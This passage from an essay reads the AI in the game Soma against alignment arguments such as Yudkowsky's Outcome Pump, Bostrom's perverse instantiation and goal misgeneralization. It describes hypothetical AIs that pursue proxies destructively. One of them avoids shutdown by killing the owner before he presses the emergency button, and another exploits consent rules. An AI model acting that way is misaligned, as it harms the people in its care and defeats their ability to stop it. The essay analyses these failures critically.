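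None of these people is known mainly for work on AI safety, but two of the philosophers had written about problems similar to the WAU's. In 2010 Chalmers published a long paper on what might follow if machines surpassed human intelligence. It covers most of Soma's subject matter, including how to give such machines acceptable values and whether a person would survive being uploaded. It is unclear whether Grip had read it. Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody should try to build conscious machines, because the first ones would probably be badly flawed and suffer for it. Carl Semken's copy resembles that warning far more than it resembles thought experiments about paper clips.

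Grip has continued to describe Soma as a game about consciousness since its release. The abstract of his 2016 conference talk, *SOMA - Crafting Existential Dread*, describes the game's purpose as exploring the disturbing side of consciousness, the self and being human, and doesn't mention the control of AI. When he announced Ontos in December 2025, he said that "SOMA tackled consciousness", according to Gematsu's *Kepler Interactive and Frictional Games announce sci-fi mystery thriller ONTOS* (2025). Ian Thomas, who worked on Soma's scripting and level design, calls it a game about identity in GamesRadar+'s *Soma raises questions you may not want answered*.

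The WAU seems to have been a secondary interest, and Grip's interview with Kotaku is still his fullest account of it. He says there that the problem is that "it's very, very hard to program nuances". Yudkowsky had argued much the same thing eight years before the game came out, and explained why in much more detail.

### Wishes that come true

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a gadget called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome happens, so whatever its owner specifies eventually happens. The owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. Since the pump doesn't take instructions in English, he picks her out with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. His request is met when the gas main explodes and throws her body high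 into the air.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the pump a firefighter has a one in ten chance of carrying her 50 metres away, and the gas main has a one in 10,000 chance of exploding and throwing her 200 metres. The pump keeps one in a million of the 50-metre futures and one in a hundred of the 200-metre ones. Multiplying the chances gives one in ten million for the firefighter and one in a million for the explosion. The explosion was a thousand times less likely than the rescue without the pump, but is ten times more likely with it.

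The owner wanted his mother to live and used distance as a proxy. He could forbid explosions, but in Yudkowsky's next version she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Ruling out one bad outcome leaves others that nobody has thought of. Intelligence Explosion's *Value is complex and fragile* makes the same point about baking a cake, where a list of things to leave out would have to include squid and gamma radiation. People don't need the list because the bad options never occur to them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

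Even the simple wish that she survive has this problem. Yudkowsky asks whether it is worth getting the rest of her out if a beam has crushed her foot, and what to do if only her head or only her body can be saved. He adds that a cryonics team might be waiting outside to freeze the head. He also mentions Terri Schiavo, the American woman whose family fought in court for years over her feeding tube. These cases are much like those of the WAU's patients. Ross asks what is good enough, but he doesn't answer the question either.

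His argument also applies to the simplest safeguard Carthage could have tried, a rule that the WAU must ask people for consent and stop if they refuse. Under that rule, a machine that scores itself on living bodies does best with patients who never get to answer, such as the sleepers at Theta. If Carthage also required everyone to be woken once a month and asked, the machine would do best by waking them when they were too groggy to object. How quickly such rules fail depends on how hard the machine searches for ways around them. The WAU doesn't seem to search very hard, so asking might have worked tolerably well on PATHOS-II.

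Bostrom called this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) explains that the AI does what people ask, but the easiest way to do it is one they didn't foresee and wouldn't survive. If they ask it to make people smile, it may manipulate their facial muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, Bostrom suggests it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Uploading everyone and running a minute of bliss on a loop would satisfy the request even better, provided that the uploads count as "us". Grip's joke about the WAU injecting people with the right drugs is another example.

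Perverse instantiation is one of three catastrophic failures in Bostrom's book. The others are infrastructure profusion and mind crime, according to the legal scholar John Danaher, who summarised the argument in August 2014 for IEET, a technology ethics institute. Infrastructure profusion is the paper clip problem, in which an AI turns everything within reach into equipment for its goal. The gel bursting out of pipes all over PATHOS-II looks like a small case of it.

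Mind crime means mistreating conscious minds that exist only inside a computer. Bostrom worried that an AI might run large numbers of them to learn how people think, then delete them. The WAU makes minds that suffer, but it doesn't appear to run them for information, and it leaves them running. The closest match in the game is the questioning of Brandon Wan, which is done by Simon and Catherine rather than the WAU.

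The closest match to the WAU is in *Smarter Than Us* (2014) by Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford. He imagines an AI that keeps people safe by sealing them away on drips. The WAU does the same to people at Theta, using gel instead of drips. Frictional didn't necessarily take the idea from Armstrong, since the game had already been in development for years when the book came out.

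The idea is also much older than the research. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in a small town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take away anything dangerous, including woodworking tools, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, who built them to prevent another war, tries and fails to destroy the machine that controls them. Williamson's robots are far more competent than the WAU, and the people in their care are clean, safe and well fed. Because Soma is mostly about protection that damages the body, Williamson's story is a better warning about protection that works.

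### Where the WAU fits

The WAU matches alignment research most closely in its lack of malice. Kotaku contrasts it with SHODAN and GLaDOS, two famous villains from earlier games, because it doesn't cackle or even talk. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both tried to stop their readers from picturing AI as a cackling villain. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump kills the old woman without any feelings about her, and a player who goes to Alpha looking for someone to hate finds a large growth carrying out its task.

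The WAU also pursues a proxy long after it has stopped serving its purpose. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained this problem in a 2017 talk using the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), called the scene "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI, because Mickey's order left out the other things he cared about and everything went smoothly at first. The WAU is realistic in the same way, although things went smoothly for longer.

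The game was slightly ahead of the best-known arguments in that the WAU goes wrong because its surroundings change, whereas Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's machines mostly go wrong because they are so powerful. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later produced this kind of failure on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an AI to play a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ran past it to the end. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had produced the same behaviour, just as keeping people alive and keeping them well had done on PATHOS-II before the comet.

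The WAU's side effects also fit Yudkowsky's warning that a genie that doesn't share its owner's values may fail to rule out horrible consequences along the way. When the WAU repairs a corpse, people throughout the station get nosebleeds, and the gel it spreads makes fish grow strange. Nothing suggests that the WAU intended either result or slowed down because of it.

The WAU's defence against being shut down is a weaker match than it looks. The Outcome Pump has an emergency button, and its makers programmed it to avoid any future in which the owner presses it, hoping this would spare him regrets. In the story, a burning beam flattens him as he reaches for the button, because the machine scores a future in which he can't press it as highly as one in which he doesn't want to. The deaths at Omicron would be a similar case if the WAU caused them in order to stop the poison, but they may have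 been an accident. The WAU also lets Simon walk up to its heart with his poisoned arm, whereas Bostrom's AI would have stopped him much earlier, probably by never activating him.

### Where it doesn't fit

The WAU is dangerous mainly because it has the gel. A system that manages air and heating would normally be one of the genies Yudkowsky sets aside, those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A sceptic about AI risk will want to know how a program with a badly chosen goal could gain control over the physical world. Bostrom has to answer with arguments about strategy and invention, which readers may or may not find convincing. Frictional gives the WAU a black liquid that can do nearly anything, which is fair in a horror game but doesn't help answer the sceptic's question.

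The WAU isn't much of a planner either. In Danaher's summary, a small mistake in the goal is fatal because the AI has a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. Grace adds that people don't get a second try. The WAU does have some advantage, since it controls the air and the crew can't leave, but this comes from its position rather than its intelligence. It blunders for more than a year before it makes Simon. The crew also had many chances to try again. They noticed the altered gel in March 2103 and were still writing reports about it in December. Their failure looks more like an ordinary industrial disaster, in which warnings were filed but the wrong people read them, than like the scenarios Bostrom describes.

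The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's story doesn't plan. It lets time run and discards the futures that score badly, so the WAU can still be compared to it despite being clumsy. Yudkowsky notes that the discarded futures never happen, so the Pump's owner isn't killing earlier versions of himself. The WAU, however, has to do its trial and error in one timeline, so its failed attempts are still on the floor at Upsilon, asking for help.

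The biggest difference is that a comet causes the extinction in Soma. In Grace's summary, malignant failures are those that involve human extinction, and the AI causes it. According to Thomas in Frictional Games' Q&A, the script at one point had a nuclear war kill most of the world before an asteroid finished it off. The team decided this was over the top and still calls implausible plotting a "double apocalypse". Thomas doesn't mention AI in connection with either disaster.

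Without the WAU, most of the people in Soma would be dead, so even a man whose mind runs on a chip in a headless body can count as an improvement. The paper clip machine has no such defense, because the world was fine before it started. Players can side with the WAU in good conscience largely because Frictional set the game after everything the WAU might have ruined had already been destroyed.

Some researchers would also find it unrealistic that the WAU keeps people alive. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as one of several niche scenarios and say it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They expect the AI to use up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal of its own.

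Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism would say that Carthage solved a large part of the problem but got the rest wrong. Most goals that a machine might end up with don't mention people, and the WAU's does, even after the comet and the unclear process of "redefining its protocol". This partial success might well be worse for the people involved than complete failure, since an AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to keep Amy Azzaro breathing.

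### Whether it knows better

Ross and AmbiGaming Corner both think the WAU goes wrong because it doesn't understand what being human means. Bostrom's argument doesn't require the machine to be ignorant. In a line quoted in *Varieties of doom*, he writes that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" and carry on anyway, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. As far as a player can tell, the WAU could be like that. Ignorance is the more natural reading of the game, but it has dated, because a language model can now easily explain why Amy's condition is no way to keep someone alive. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this kind of understanding should make people more hopeful. He granted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he thought they had also expected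 it to be hard to write those values down in a form a machine could use. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that anyone could see its judgments by asking, though he didn't claim that it cared about those outcomes.

Yudkowsky answered that predicting what people approve of had never been the hard part. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences. In 2024 he added a note saying so to his old essay. Another reply was that a program could also phone a random person and ask what was good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders said that a stranger on the phone lacks the context and can't keep up, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Barnett seems partly right as far as Soma is concerned, because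 Carthage would no longer need the definition of a good enough human life that Ross never found. It could have the machine consult a language model about each patient, though that wouldn't determine what the machine did with the answer.

MIRI's technical agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes, uses contraception to illustrate the gap between understanding a goal and sharing it. Learning that natural selection made sex pleasant for the sake of reproduction doesn't change what people want, so they don't start to disapprove of contraceptives. Vojta Kovarik, replying to Barnett, thought that language models already cared about people's preferences, but that the hard part was getting powerful systems to keep caring under much more pressure to get results. He would be more hopeful if developers could make a model that users couldn't talk out of its guardrails, without relying on separate filters.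 A WAU that understood people's preferences but didn't care about them might be able to explain Amy's right to refuse treatment and still leave her on the wall.

### The game's reputation

Soma would make a good teaching example for alignment, but it doesn't seem to have become one. Soares used Mickey Mouse as an example, and Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains perverse instantiation with Ultron, the Marvel villain who tries to save the world by eradicating humanity. Both are easier to explain than the WAU, whose story takes about ten hours to play and is told mostly through other characters' emails.

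According to Kotaku, the most heated discussion on the game's subreddit was about whether the WAU was humanity's best bet. This is close to the alignment question of how far to trust a powerful system because its intentions seem good, but players mostly argued from the game's logs and didn't use researchers' vocabulary. TV Tropes lists the WAU under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", its heading for artificial minds that go bad, and says it has "noble aims and abominable methods".

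Most published criticism is about identity. Calixto and the reviewer at Tampere University both build their essays around the coin toss, and the reviewer describes the WAU in passing as "blindly adhering to its primary programming". The Aarhus University page uses Alan Turing and Thomas Nagel to discuss whether a human mind becomes less human in a robot's body. AmbiGaming Corner comes closest to an alignment reading, describing the WAU as following an incomplete program and producing incomplete lives, but soon moves on to what makes a life worth living. Grip and Thomas describe the game in the same terms, so the critics' focus on identity is reasonable.

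Smith, in *Ideologies Kinda Feller* (2024), has little interest in the philosophy. He divides audiences into people who like art about ideologies and people who like art about individuals, and suggests Soma as a test of which kind someone is. He finds its big questions compelling but "sophomoric", and thinks the ending hurts because Simon is alone and frightened, whatever the truth about souls and copies. He thinks Catherine can build the ARK because she is lonely and bad at friendship, which makes it easier for her to see people as data. He mentions the WAU only in part of one parenthesis, writing that its gel keeps everything alive "as if machines are able to understand life in binary terms only".

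Yet Smith describes the WAU's kind of mistake very well when writing about other games, without connecting it to the WAU. In *The Sims*, he says, a player who gets promoted, buys expensive things and starts a family has always succeeded, even though the same life might make a real person deeply unhappy. When large numbers of homeless people appeared in players' cities in *SimCity*, players and developers treated them as a bug and got rid of them. Both games use a score to stand in for a good life, and nothing in either game detects when the score has stopped measuring one.
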